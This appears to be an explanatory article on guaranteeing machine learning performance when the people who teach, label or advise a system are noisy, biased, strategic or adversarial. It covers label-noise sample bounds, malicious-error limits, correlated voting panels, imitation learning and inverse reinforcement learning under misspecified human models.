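# Guaranteeing machine learning performance when human users are suboptimal or adversarial

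## What is guaranteed, and what is assumed about the person

A performance guarantee is a proved statement that a machine learning system's loss, error rate or safety stays within a stated bound whenever stated assumptions hold. Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from data, much of which comes from people. People also correct these systems, act on their output and sometimes try to break them. The assumptions therefore usually include one about a person, such as that a label is correct or that an answer is honest. A human model is an assumption about how a person's behaviour depends on what the person wants and knows.

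Researchers have worried almost since learning theory began that people will not behave as it assumes. Leslie Valiant introduced the standard account of learning from examples in 1984 and proposed a version with false examples a year later (Servedio, 2025, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*).

### The people around the machine

A doctor who overrides a computer's risk score changes what happens to the patient, so the score's accuracy alone doesn't describe the result. *Machine Learning for Humans* (Hilgard, 2021) uses this case to argue that the human and the machine need to be analyzed together. What that analysis includes depends on the person's role.

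A teacher supplies the examples from which a system learns, like a driver whose recorded trips train a self-driving car. A mentor answers questions while the system is running, like an owner whose household robot asks what to do about a lit candle because it has never encountered one. A partner acts alongside the machine, for instance when the two carry a sofa upstairs. A decision-maker, like the doctor with the risk score, makes the choice, and the machine only advises. An operator gives commands that the machine carries out, like a driver pressing the pedal in a car with automatic emergency braking. A judge evaluates the machine's outputs, for instance by picking the better of two chatbot answers. An attacker wants the system to fail, and might word a request so that a chatbot gives out what its developer meant it to withhold.

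### Policies, rewards and regret

The state of a robot vacuum cleaner consists of its position, its battery charge and which rooms are dirty. Its actions are to drive, clean or return to the dock. A reward function gives states and actions a numerical score that represents what the owner wants. It might give plus 1 for each clean room and minus 10 for a flat battery. A policy is a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does, such as "if the charge is below 20%, go to the dock; otherwise, clean the nearest dirty room".

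A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the reward function and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The optimal policy maximizes the expected total reward, often with later rewards counting somewhat less.

Real users do not supply a reward function the way textbook problems do. As Brown (2025) points out in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, writing a good reward function is error-prone even for experts, while demonstrations and preferences are easier to give but ambiguous and noisy. Inferring what users want from what they do therefore requires a model of human behavior. A common model treats people as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better options with exponentially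 higher probability.

A learner's regret is the total reward a comparison policy would have earned minus the total reward the learner earned. For example, if the best policy would have earned 100 points in a week and the robot earned 88, the robot's regret relative to that policy is 12.

### Four forms of guarantee

A regret bound caps that shortfall over a whole run. Many such bounds grow with the square root of the number of rounds, T. If the cap is 2√T, the learner loses at most 20 points in 100 rounds and at most 200 in 10,000, so the maximum average loss per round falls from 0.2 to 0.02. The bound applies only to the total, so the losses may all fall within a short stretch of rounds. The comparison policy matters just as much, because a learner with low regret against a poor policy may still perform poorly.

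When a learner trains on a finite batch of examples and is then used on new ones, the usual guarantee is the high-probability bound of "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. Servedio illustrates it with a small child looking at a picture book. An adult says whether each picture shows a dog, and the child forms a rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule errs on at most a fraction ε of new pictures from the same source. Both numbers are necessary because δ allows for the chance that the child sees an unrepresentative set of pictures, and ε allows for rare breeds that even a good set may leave out.

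Some systems return a list of candidate answers, called a prediction set, and the coverage rate is how often that list contains the true answer. For example, a program that lists possible diagnoses for a skin photograph might have 90% coverage. That figure is usually an average, so coverage could be 97% on common moles and 60% on a rare tumour. It also describes only the list, so a doctor can still pick the wrong diagnosis from it.

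Some safety guarantees involve no probability and hold for every user command and every disturbance within stated physical limits. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. Suppose the control system obeys the driver only if the car could still stop within the clear road ahead afterwards, and otherwise brakes at full force. If the car starts with enough clear road to stop, it will never hit a stationary obstacle, whatever the driver does with the pedals. The proof needs no model of the driver, but it fails if the brakes, road surface or sensors are worse than assumed.

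### From the optimal person to the unlimited adversary

Assumptions about people can be roughly ordered, starting with the optimal person, who always answers or acts in the best way for the shared goal. A randomly mistaken person shares the goal but occasionally errs at random. A systematically biased person errs in the same direction on the same kinds of cases. These last two are suboptimal but don't intend harm.

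A strategic person pursues their own goal. Shao (2024), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning under Social and Adversarial Data Sources*, gives the example of college applicants who take easier courses to raise their grade average. They do this to get admitted, and the damage to the classifier is a side effect. An adversary intends the damage. A corruption budget limits the number or share of answers the adversary can falsify; without one, the adversary can falsify them all. An adaptive adversary reacts to what the system has done, whereas an oblivious one fixes its behaviour in advance.

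Going down the ladder can cost a guarantee some of its size, its form or its existence. Labelled examples show all three losses.

The more often a person mislabels examples, the more examples a learner needs. Suppose a learner must choose among 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is right, and wants an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. It picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. If each label is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else, a rule with true error R disagrees with a share η + R(1 − 2η) of the labels. At η = 30%, the right rule disagrees with 30% of them and a rule with 10% error disagrees with 34%. The gap between the two rules is four points, instead of ten with correct labels, and a smaller gap takes more data to detect. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) shows that the number of examples that suffices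 grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)². Here, that is about 13,000 labels when 10% are wrong, 53,000 at 30% and 850,000 at 45%. At 50%, the labels are random, so no amount of data is enough.

The same kind of loss appears when people are strategic. If applicants are honest, a learner that discards at least half of the remaining candidate rules after each mistake narrows 1,000 rules to one after about ten mistakes. Shao shows that the number of mistakes becomes proportional to the number of rules, rather than to its logarithm, when the learner does not know how far applicants can alter their features and cannot see their original features before choosing a rule.

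A guarantee becomes weaker when its benchmark does. If the people who labeled the data didn't follow any of the candidate rules, there may be no candidate that fits every label. The learner can then aim only for an error rate within ε of the best candidate's, which is called agnostic learning. For example, if the best checklist disagrees with the doctors on 12% of cases, the guarantee allows disagreement on up to 12% plus ε. That guarantee is valid, but it is of little use to a hospital that hoped for 5%.

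No learner can guarantee a low error if an adversary can make two different rules produce the same data. In Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, the adversary has unbounded computing power, sees the learner's entire history, and can replace a share of the examples. Suppose the learner wants an error below 10%, and two candidate rules agree on a common case but differ on a rare one that makes up 10% of the data. The adversary replaces an average of one example in eleven with the rare case under the wrong label. Of the ten honest examples that remain, an average of one is the rare case with the right label. The learner therefore sees the rare case equally often with each label, whichever rule is true, and more data doesn't help. Diochnos shows that, in general, no learner can reach an error below ε once the adversary controls a share ε/(1 + ε) of the examples.

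What a person can change often matters more than whether they mean harm. Diochnos also describes a result by Sloan about an adversary who can change only labels, and only when a coin toss allows it. The number of examples that is enough under random flips is also enough against this adversary, because each flip the adversary declines to make leaves a correct label, which favours the true rule. Such an adversary could imitate an expert who makes more mistakes on hard cases, so the same number of examples is also enough when labellers' error rates vary from case to case, provided the rates stay below a known cap under one half. If people are wrong more than half the time on some kind of case, extra data make the learner more confident in the wrong answer there.

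The learner's error rises quickly when the adversary can choose which labels to change. In an example that Diochnos constructs, changing barely more than 2.5% of the labels is enough to push the error to 5%. The adversary makes all its changes in one region that holds about 5% of the cases, flipping just over half of the labels there.

### Eleven advisers

A homeowner asks eleven advisers whether a crack in a wall is dangerous and follows the majority. Each adviser is wrong on 30% of such questions. How often is the majority wrong?

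If the errors are independent, the chance that exactly k advisers err is the number of ways to pick k out of eleven, times 0.3 to the power k, times 0.7 to the power 11 − k. The majority is wrong when six or more err. The chance of exactly six errors is 462 × 0.000729 × 0.16807, or 5.66%. Seven adds 1.73%, eight 0.37%, nine 0.05% and the rest almost nothing. The total is 7.8%, about a quarter of a single adviser's 30% error rate. With 21 advisers it would be 2.6%, and it keeps falling towards zero as the panel grows. This result is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785.

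Now suppose all eleven learned the trade from the same faulty handbook and always err together. The panel is then wrong 30% of the time, as often as a single adviser, though no adviser has become less competent or less honest. If they err together on half of the questions and independently on the rest, the panel is wrong about 19% of the time, halfway between 30% and the rate for fully independent errors.

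*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) notes that human votes are correlated because people deliberate, use common sources and sometimes vote strategically. Adding voters therefore helps much less than it would if votes were independent. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives a formula for the error that remains however large the committee grows. That error is about 23% when members are right 70% of the time and the hidden variables behind their votes have a correlation of 0.5.

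Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect in a panel of nine language models from seven developers, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was right on 72% of 1,000 items, about the same as its best single member (71.8%). If the models' errors had been independent, it would have been right on about 94%. By a standard formula for correlated samples, the nine votes carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Panels of ten human labels did better, equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three datasets, though that estimate treats the human annotators as interchangeable.

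The homeowner cannot tell from a single vote whether the advisers' errors are independent or shared. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, stress that a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. An eleven-to-nothing vote is right 99.99% of the time if errors are independent, but only 70% of the time if they are fully shared. A long record of votes reveals more. Independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would be unanimous on only 2% of questions, so frequent unanimity suggests shared errors unless the questions were easy.

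Finally, if four of the eleven advisers answer wrongly on purpose, two mistakes among the seven honest advisers are enough to make the majority wrong. The chance of no mistakes is 0.7⁷, or 8.2%, and the chance of exactly one is 7 × 0.3 × 0.7⁶, or 24.7%. The majority is wrong in the remaining 67% of cases. If the seven never made mistakes, the four could not have made the majority wrong, so these failures come from deliberate and honest errors combined.

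| Advisers who always answer wrongly | Honest mistakes that make the majority wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 11 | 7.8% |
| 1 | 5 of 10 | 15% |
| 2 | 4 of 9 | 27% |
| 3 | 3 of 8 | 45% |
| 4 | 2 of 7 | 67% |
| 5 | 1 of 6 | 88% |
| 6 | none | 100% |

With three hostile members, the homeowner would already do better to ask one honest adviser and go home.

Strategic advisers do less harm than the same number of hostile ones. Suppose the four work for a repair firm and always answer "dangerous". When the crack is harmless, the majority is wrong 67% of the time, as before. When it is dangerous, the four are right, and the majority is wrong only if at least six of the other seven are, which happens 0.4% of the time. If half of all cracks are dangerous, the majority is wrong about 34% of the time overall.

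When six members of the panel are hostile and nothing marks out the five honest ones, no rule for combining the votes can guarantee better than even odds. The homeowner could reverse the advice of a member known to be always wrong, but the hostile six need not always be wrong. Five of them can favour the false answer 70% of the time, as often as the honest advisers favour the true one, while the sixth tosses a coin. The homeowner then faces five advisers who lean one way, five who lean the other and one who is guessing, with no way to tell which five are honest.

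## Learning a goal from imperfect demonstrations

A courier steers a small delivery robot through a park by remote control while the robot records its camera feed and the courier's turns. Later, the robot has to make the trip alone. The simplest way for it to learn is behavioural cloning, which treats every moment of the recording as a labelled example and fits a policy that predicts the courier's action.

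Suppose each step of a trip earns between zero and one point, and the fitted policy disagrees with the courier in a fraction ε of the situations the courier meets. One wrong turn can take the robot somewhere the courier never drove, where the recording gives no guidance. In the worst case, the robot then earns nothing for the rest of the trip. Over a trip of H steps, the robot loses at most εH(H + 1)/2 points. If ε is 0.1%, that limit is about 5 out of 100 points on a 100-step trip and about 500 out of 1,000 on a 1,000-step trip.

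This bound compares the robot with the courier, not with the best possible driver. If the courier earns 60 points where 100 were possible, a perfect copy also earns 60, and more recordings only bring the robot closer to 60. The robot's regret against the best policy is the courier's shortfall of 40 points plus whatever the robot loses by copying imperfectly.

### Experts the learner cannot copy

Some learners cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour everywhere, even with unlimited recordings. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies such learners, for example a self-driving car that cannot recognize hand gestures at a junction, or a humanoid robot whose body differs from a person's.

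Such a learner can still get a guarantee from a modest number of demonstrations. If it knows how the environment responds to its actions and has a finite list of candidate policies, it can compare every pair of candidates against the demonstrations. Its shortfall is then at most three times the mismatch between the expert and the closest candidate, multiplied by the effective length of the task, plus a term that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. But comparing every pair is computationally infeasible when the candidates are neural networks. A lower bound that Espinosa-Dice and colleagues take from earlier work shows that, in the worst case, any learner needs a number of queries proportional to the number of candidates, even if the expert will rate any action on request. A task with 30 yes-or-no decisions can have a billion candidate policies.

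Their practical algorithm therefore relies on an extra condition. It alternates between finding a reward function under which the expert clearly outscores the learner and improving the learner under that reward. The learner practises from situations in the expert's recordings instead of always starting from the beginning. With unlimited recordings, its average shortfall after n rounds is at most

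Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(ln|R| / n),

where |R| is the number of possible reward functions and ε is the error left in each round of practice. More practice shrinks the second term and more rounds shrink the third, but nothing shrinks the first. The quantity ε_Π compares the improvement that the best action would bring at the expert's states with the improvement that the learner's own policies can bring, in the worst case over rewards. If it is 0.05, the learner may stay 5 points short on a 100-step task however long it practises. The extra condition is that ε_Π does not grow with the length of the task. This term then grows in proportion to H, so the errors do not compound as they do in cloning.

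The same analysis shows how mediocre demonstrators can be useful. A robot gains little from practising in situations it could never reach by itself, so recordings of a clumsy driver with the same machine may provide better starting points than recordings of a brilliant driver with a better machine. But the bound is still relative to the expert's total score, so an expert who earns 60 points out of 100 limits the performance it can guarantee.

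### Working back from choices to a goal

To outperform the courier, the robot needs to identify the courier's goal. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers a reward function from demonstrations and then plans its own actions to maximize that reward.

Suppose the robot can cross a lawn or take a path around it, which adds three minutes. It loses one point for each extra minute and w points for damaging the grass, and it knows everything except w. The robot picks a candidate value for w and calculates what each action would be worth: −3 for the path and −w for the lawn. (In longer tasks this means solving a whole planning problem, because an action's value includes all the reward that can follow it.) It then computes how probable the courier's actual choices would have been under that value, repeats this for other values of w, and favours the values that make those choices probable.

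That probability usually comes from the Boltzmann-rational model of the person. In its exact form, the Boltzmann formula, the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b)).

Here Q(a) is the value of action a, the sum runs over all available actions b, and β is the person's reliability. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best action. If w is 4, the path is better by one point. A courier with β = 1 takes it e/(e + 1) = 73% of the time, and a courier with β = 3 takes it 95% of the time. Only the product of β and the difference in value matters, so a careless person with strong preferences can behave just like a careful person with mild ones.

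In the Bayesian version, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, the system keeps a probability for every candidate reward. Suppose w is either 2 or 4, with even odds at first, and the courier takes the path three times and crosses the lawn once. Each trip by the path multiplies the odds for w = 4 by exp(β), and each crossing divides them by exp(β), so the four trips multiply them by exp(2β). The robot's probability that w is 4 therefore rises to 88% if β = 1, and to 99.8% if β = 3.

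A robot that imitates its teacher would still cross the lawn one time in four, while a robot that has inferred w = 4 always takes the path and so does better than its teacher. When the human model is right, random mistakes mean that the learner needs more demonstrations, but they don't reduce its final performance.

Even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour is not enough to determine what they want. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives an example in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability. For the courier who takes the path 73% of the time, the path then earns −0.31 and the lawn −1.31. A person with β = 1 who considered only these immediate rewards would behave exactly like the courier. Many other rewards fit equally well. The ambiguity does no harm when a system compares policies in the environment where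 it watched the person, because every such reward ranks those policies the same way. It matters when the environment changes, for instance when the park opens a new bridge.

### Teachers who are poor throughout

Random slips are easier to handle than consistent errors. Inverse reinforcement learning typically seeks a reward that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal (Brown, Goo et al., 2019, *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*). If the courier crosses the lawn on most trips because the remote control is awkward, the robot learns that the grass hardly matters.

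T-REX learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a neural network to score each situation so that better-ranked demonstrations get higher total scores. T-REX models the probability that one demonstration ranks above another with the Boltzmann formula for two options, using their total scores as the values. A second program then learns to maximize the score. If three runs of a walking robot cover 5, 10 and 15 metres and rank in that order, a score that rises with distance fits the ranking, and maximizing it can take the robot well past 15 metres.

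Brown, Goo and their co-authors tested T-REX on eight Atari games, mostly with half-trained game-playing programs as the demonstrators. It beat the best demonstration in seven of them. In Breakout, it scored 221 against the best demonstration's 32, while a cloning method scored 13. In Hero, it scored zero against 13,235, and in Pong the learned score rewarded long games over winning ones. Its most striking success was in Q*bert, where it scored over 32,000 against 800, but the learned score tracked the real one poorly, so beating the demonstrator does not prove that a system has learned the goal. With demonstrations from human novices, T-REX beat the best player in three games out of five.

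T-REX can also learn from rankings that contain errors. Crowd workers ranked 63% to 88% of demonstration pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX using their rankings still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. A follow-up, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), replaced human rankings with automatic ones by adding noise to the behaviour and ranking the noisier runs lower. This method beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, and the paper gives a sufficient condition for surpassing the demonstrator.

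The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires a cap on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible total, instead of the ranking or the Boltzmann formula. It keeps every reward function consistent with all the caps. In the park, suppose one courier always crosses the lawn and loses at most 2 points per trip compared with the best route. The penalty is w points for crossing and 3 for taking the path, so w can be at most 5. A second courier always takes the path and loses at most 1 point, so w must be at least 2. Together, the two caps put w between 2 and 5 without assuming that either courier takes the best route.

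Each new demonstrator can only shrink this feasible reward set, and Kim and colleagues prove two bounds on how far the set can be from the rewards that make the ideal policy optimal. The first bound is small when some mixture of the demonstrators is almost optimal. The second doesn't need a good demonstrator, but it requires that for every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator is already close to their cap and would exceed it under that reward.

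They tested the second case on a grid with twenty hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. When scored by the reward learned from a single demonstrator, the truly best behaviour fell 0.389 short of optimal on their scale. With all twenty demonstrators, this gap fell to 0.043. For a standard method that fits one reward to the pooled demonstrations, the gap fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method favours whatever most demonstrators do, and most of them missed any given shortcut.

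Each cap must be at least as large as the demonstrator's actual loss. If w is 1, the second courier loses 2 points per trip, so a declared cap of 1 excludes the correct reward, and further demonstrations cannot bring it back. Caps that are too generous leave a large set of possible rewards. However tight the caps are, the set always contains the reward that scores everything equally, under which everyone is optimal. That reward passes the test in both theorems but is useless for planning, so Kim and colleagues choose the reward in the set that most separates the demonstrators from a deliberately weak baseline policy.

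### Bounding the loss without knowing the goal

A robot that has inferred a probable goal still has to decide whether its policy is good enough. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) turns the remaining uncertainty about the reward into a bound on the policy's loss. The method takes as input the demonstrations, an assumption about how reliable they are, a model of how the environment responds to actions, and the policy to be checked, which may come from any source.

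The computer draws a large sample of reward functions, each as often as the demonstrations make it plausible. For each one, it subtracts the checked policy's expected total from the best policy's, which gives the loss if that reward were the true one. It then sorts the losses. To cap the loss for 95% of the plausible rewards, it could read off the 95th percentile, but a finite sample might put that figure too low. With N samples it therefore takes the loss in position

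k = 0.95N + 1.645√(N × 0.95 × 0.05) − ½,

rounded up. For 1,000 samples this is the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th, and the margin gives 95% confidence that the cap is high enough.

In the park, always taking the path loses nothing if w is 4 and one point if w is 2. After the four trips, a robot that assumes β = 1 gives w = 2 a probability of 12%, so its bound on the loss is one point. A robot that assumes β = 3 gives w = 2 a probability of 0.25%, so its bound is zero.

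Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random grid worlds with perfect demonstrations. Their bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and it held in 98% of cases. An older bound, based on how often the expert visits each kind of terrain, gave 142.59 and 47.53. Those figures are uninformative because, given the scale of the rewards in these grids, no policy can lose more than 10. The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. To get the tighter bound, Brown and Niekum give up a worst-case guarantee over all rewards and ignore those that the demonstrations make implausible under the human model.

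In a driving simulator, one demonstration of safe driving was enough to rank three policies correctly. The bound was 0.85 for a policy that never crashed, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars and 2.44 for one that aimed at them. A worst-case bound based on the same terrain counts ranked the safe policy last, because that policy kept to the right-hand lane, whereas the demonstrator changed lanes at random.

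The method's weak point is its assumption about how reliable the demonstrator is. When the demonstrator acted at random a fifth of the time, reliability settings above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds. At a setting of 50, the method treated the random actions as deliberate, and the bound often fell below the true loss.

The method is also slow, because each sampled reward requires solving a new planning problem. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by using ranked demonstrations, as in T-REX. Checking a candidate reward then only requires adding up its scores along each demonstration, and a laptop can draw 100,000 samples in five minutes.

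### Knowing when to stop

A robot can also use a bound on its loss to decide when it has seen enough demonstrations. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) recompute the bound after every demonstration and stop when it falls below a threshold the user chooses. To make the threshold easier to interpret, they divide the loss by that of a random policy, so 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than chance.

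In the courier example, suppose the robot stops once it assigns 95% probability to one value of w. If it assumes β = 1, it waits until one route is three trips ahead of the other, which makes the odds exp(3), or about 20 to 1. If it assumes β = 3, a single trip is enough. But if the courier's true β is 1, that trip follows the wrong route, and the robot learns the wrong goal, 27% of the time instead of less than 5%.

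On small simulated grids, the bound came close to zero within five or six demonstrations. Older terrain-counting guarantees would have required 65,000 to 3.7 million, depending on the threshold. Trinh and colleagues also replaced some of the demonstrations with suboptimal ones. The rate of the dangerous error, stopping while the loss is still above the threshold, stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

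Eleven people then taught the system two simulated tasks, with the threshold at 0.3. On average, 14% of their demonstrations were suboptimal in one task and 8% in the other, even though some participants had designed the reward themselves. The system stopped after seeing the right action in 22% to 25% of the states, while two simpler stopping rules needed 45% to 69%. Participants rated the resulting behaviour slightly higher than they did with the simpler rules, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. The results are encouraging for ordinary mistakes, but the study is too small to show how often the system would stop too early with real users.

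### When the assumed reliability is slightly wrong

Nobody knows a person's β exactly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) calculates how much an error in β worsens the result when demonstrations are plentiful. The paper's system also reduces the ambiguity of rewards by choosing the environments in which the expert demonstrates. Watching the courier with one gate closed and then another can distinguish goals that look identical in a single layout. In a test with 100 mazes, a version that always chose the most informative maze did as well with 20 demonstrations as a system that took the mazes in turn did with 100.

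If the assumed reliability is right, the loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. If it is wrong, a second term appears, which is at most a constant times

(β_true / β_assumed − 1)².

A 10% error in the reliability thus adds at most 0.01 times a constant, and a 20% error adds at most 0.04 times the same constant. The constant depends on how strongly the expert's behaviour responds to the size of the rewards. The error is squared because performance is nearly flat close to the optimum, so small departures from the best policy reduce it very little. More demonstrations do not shrink this term, because they only describe the person's actual behaviour more precisely.

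The result requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of known features and the person to follow a version of the Boltzmann formula exactly. It also requires the error in β to be small enough that a rescaled copy of the true reward, close to the original, explains everything the person does. Finally, Villin and colleagues measure performance with a bonus for randomness, and the robot acts partly at random. This use of randomness accounts for the whole loss when only β is wrong, because the learned reward is then just too large or too small, and a robot that always took the highest-valued action would choose the same route anyway.

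The result is less reassuring for a robot with only a handful of demonstrations. Brown and Niekum fix the overall size of the reward weights, so an error in β makes the robot too confident in the wrong weights, as with the setting of 50, rather than harmlessly changing their scale. Villin and colleagues' bound covers a person who is slightly mistaken about the goal, since a nearby reward still explains their behavior, but not someone with a bias that no nearby reward can reproduce.

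## When the assumed model of human error is wrong

A courier can leave a parcel in a locker one minute away or carry it to the customer's door, five minutes away. The courier values a delivery to the door at 10 points and one to the locker at 4, but considers only the next three minutes. The courier therefore leaves every parcel in the locker.

A robot that watches these trips assumes that the courier is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. It considers two possible goals, the true one and one with the two values swapped. Because most customers want their parcels at the door, it gives the true goal a prior probability of 90%. A Boltzmann-rational courier with that goal would use the locker on only 0.25% of trips, against 99.75% with the swapped goal. One trip to the locker therefore multiplies the odds of the swapped goal by about 403 and raises its probability to 98%. The robot then uses the locker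 for its own deliveries and loses 6 points each time. Further locker trips by the courier raise the probability of the swapped goal even more. Assuming a less reliable courier only delays the mistake, since ten locker trips with β = 0.1 have the same effect as one with β = 1.

A robot with the right model would have learned nothing from the trips, because a courier this short-sighted uses the locker under either goal. It would have stayed 90% sure of the true goal and taken parcels to the door.

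### Why behaviour alone does not reveal the goal

The robot could test for short-sightedness by watching deliveries to a door only two minutes away. A courier who wants to reach the door would now go there, and one who prefers the locker would not. This test works because the robot is comparing only two explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that there are always other explanations that no such test can tell apart.

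They describe a person as a goal plus a planner, which is whatever turns the goal into actions, including every bias. Suppose the robot knows exactly what the courier would do in every possible situation. Each row of this table predicts precisely that behaviour:

| Planner | Goal |
|---|---|
| Looks three minutes ahead and seeks the highest total | Door 10, locker 4 |
| Looks three minutes ahead and seeks the lowest total | Door −10, locker −4 |
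| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the courier actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the courier actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Follows fixed habits, whatever the goal | Everything is worth 0 |

A perfectly rational courier with one goal behaves just like a perfectly anti-rational courier with the opposite goal. Many other explanations fit the same behavior, such as a courier who is rational on weekdays but becomes anti-rational and adopts the opposite goal at weekends. Every goal is consistent with the behavior, because a courier with fixed habits would act the same way whatever the goal was.

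When several explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the goal. Running that planner on that goal produces the courier's behaviour, so the program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The explanations based on habits and on immediate rewards come close to this minimum, since each adds only a few lines of code to the program for the behaviour. The explanation in which the courier seeks the lowest total is only two minus signs longer than the short-sighted one. A preference for simplicity therefore favours empty explanations and doesn't distinguish the true goal from its opposite.

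Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a believable account of a person takes more code because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. The result also depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could give the believable account the shortest code.

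An assumption about which goals are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, does narrow the possibilities. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and no amount of observed behaviour can supply it. People must share many normative assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is going wrong. The Boltzmann model is also a normative assumption. It excludes the courier who seeks the lowest total, but also the short-sighted courier.

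Evidence about a person's thoughts can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he will win. Her call fits both explanations, but her reasoning would distinguish them if an observer could tell which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob's manner.

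### How much a small error can cost

No human model will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one gives a nearly correct goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure a model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average, over the person's actions, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the assumed one. In the park, if crossing the lawn costs w = 4 points, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts the path 73% of the time. If the courier actually takes it 80% of the time, the divergence is

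0.8 ln(0.8/0.731) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.269) = 0.013.

For the courier with the locker, it is 6.

Hong and colleagues' negative result concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. Given any assumed model and any set of recordings, they construct a true human model that is as close to the assumed one as desired in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. Suppose the recording contains a turn of 12 degrees, and a person with the true goal strongly favors angles within a millionth of a degree of 12. This quirk barely changes the divergence between the two models because it affects such a narrow range. But it makes the recorded turn the most likely one under the true goal, while a learner whose model omits the quirk attributes the turn to some other goal. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice,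 since the person's quirks would have to fall exactly on the recorded actions.

Their positive result requires strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. An action that loses favour as a parameter rises then cannot regain it later. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most

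(2/c) × the average divergence in the situations the person meets.

The reason is easiest to see when recordings are plentiful. The learner chooses the reward that makes the recorded actions least surprising on average, where surprise is the negative logarithm of an action's probability. Because people act partly at random, no model can bring average surprise below a certain minimum. At the true reward, the assumed model's average surprise exceeds this minimum by exactly the divergence. Average surprise at the chosen reward can't be below the minimum either, so the two rewards differ in average surprise by at most the divergence. Since average surprise rises steeply away from the chosen reward, the true reward must be nearby.

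In the park, suppose the robot knows that w lies between 2 and 5. Then c is 0.105 and the bound limits the error to 0.49 points. The robot would actually infer w = 4.39, an error of 0.39. If w could be as high as 10, c would fall to 0.0009 and the bound would rise to 5.3 points, making it nearly useless. Someone who cares that much about the grass almost always takes the path, so the robot can learn little from their behaviour about how much they care.

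Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that short-sightedness causes. They express short-sightedness through the discount rate, the share of its value that a reward keeps when it arrives one step later. The divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in this rate, but the constant is very large. With five possible actions, rewards up to 3, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500.

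Their experiments are more encouraging than that number. Ten people played a game that involved landing a spacecraft on a pad, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and then inferred the pad's location from the program's behaviour. As they moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards the imitation, the error in the inferred location fell. However, the test had only one unknown number, and each step led straight towards the right model, while researchers improving a human model in practice don't know which changes will bring it closer to the right one.

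### Which errors are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) studied how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before a learner with unlimited data goes wrong. They found that the Boltzmann model still leads to the right optimal policy if, in every situation, the person takes the best action most often and every other action occasionally. The courier who takes the path 80% of the time meets this condition, but the one who always uses the locker does not. For the learner to rank all policies correctly, including mediocre ones, the person must follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, although the assumed β may be wrong. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour can go wrong if the person departs from that assumption at all.

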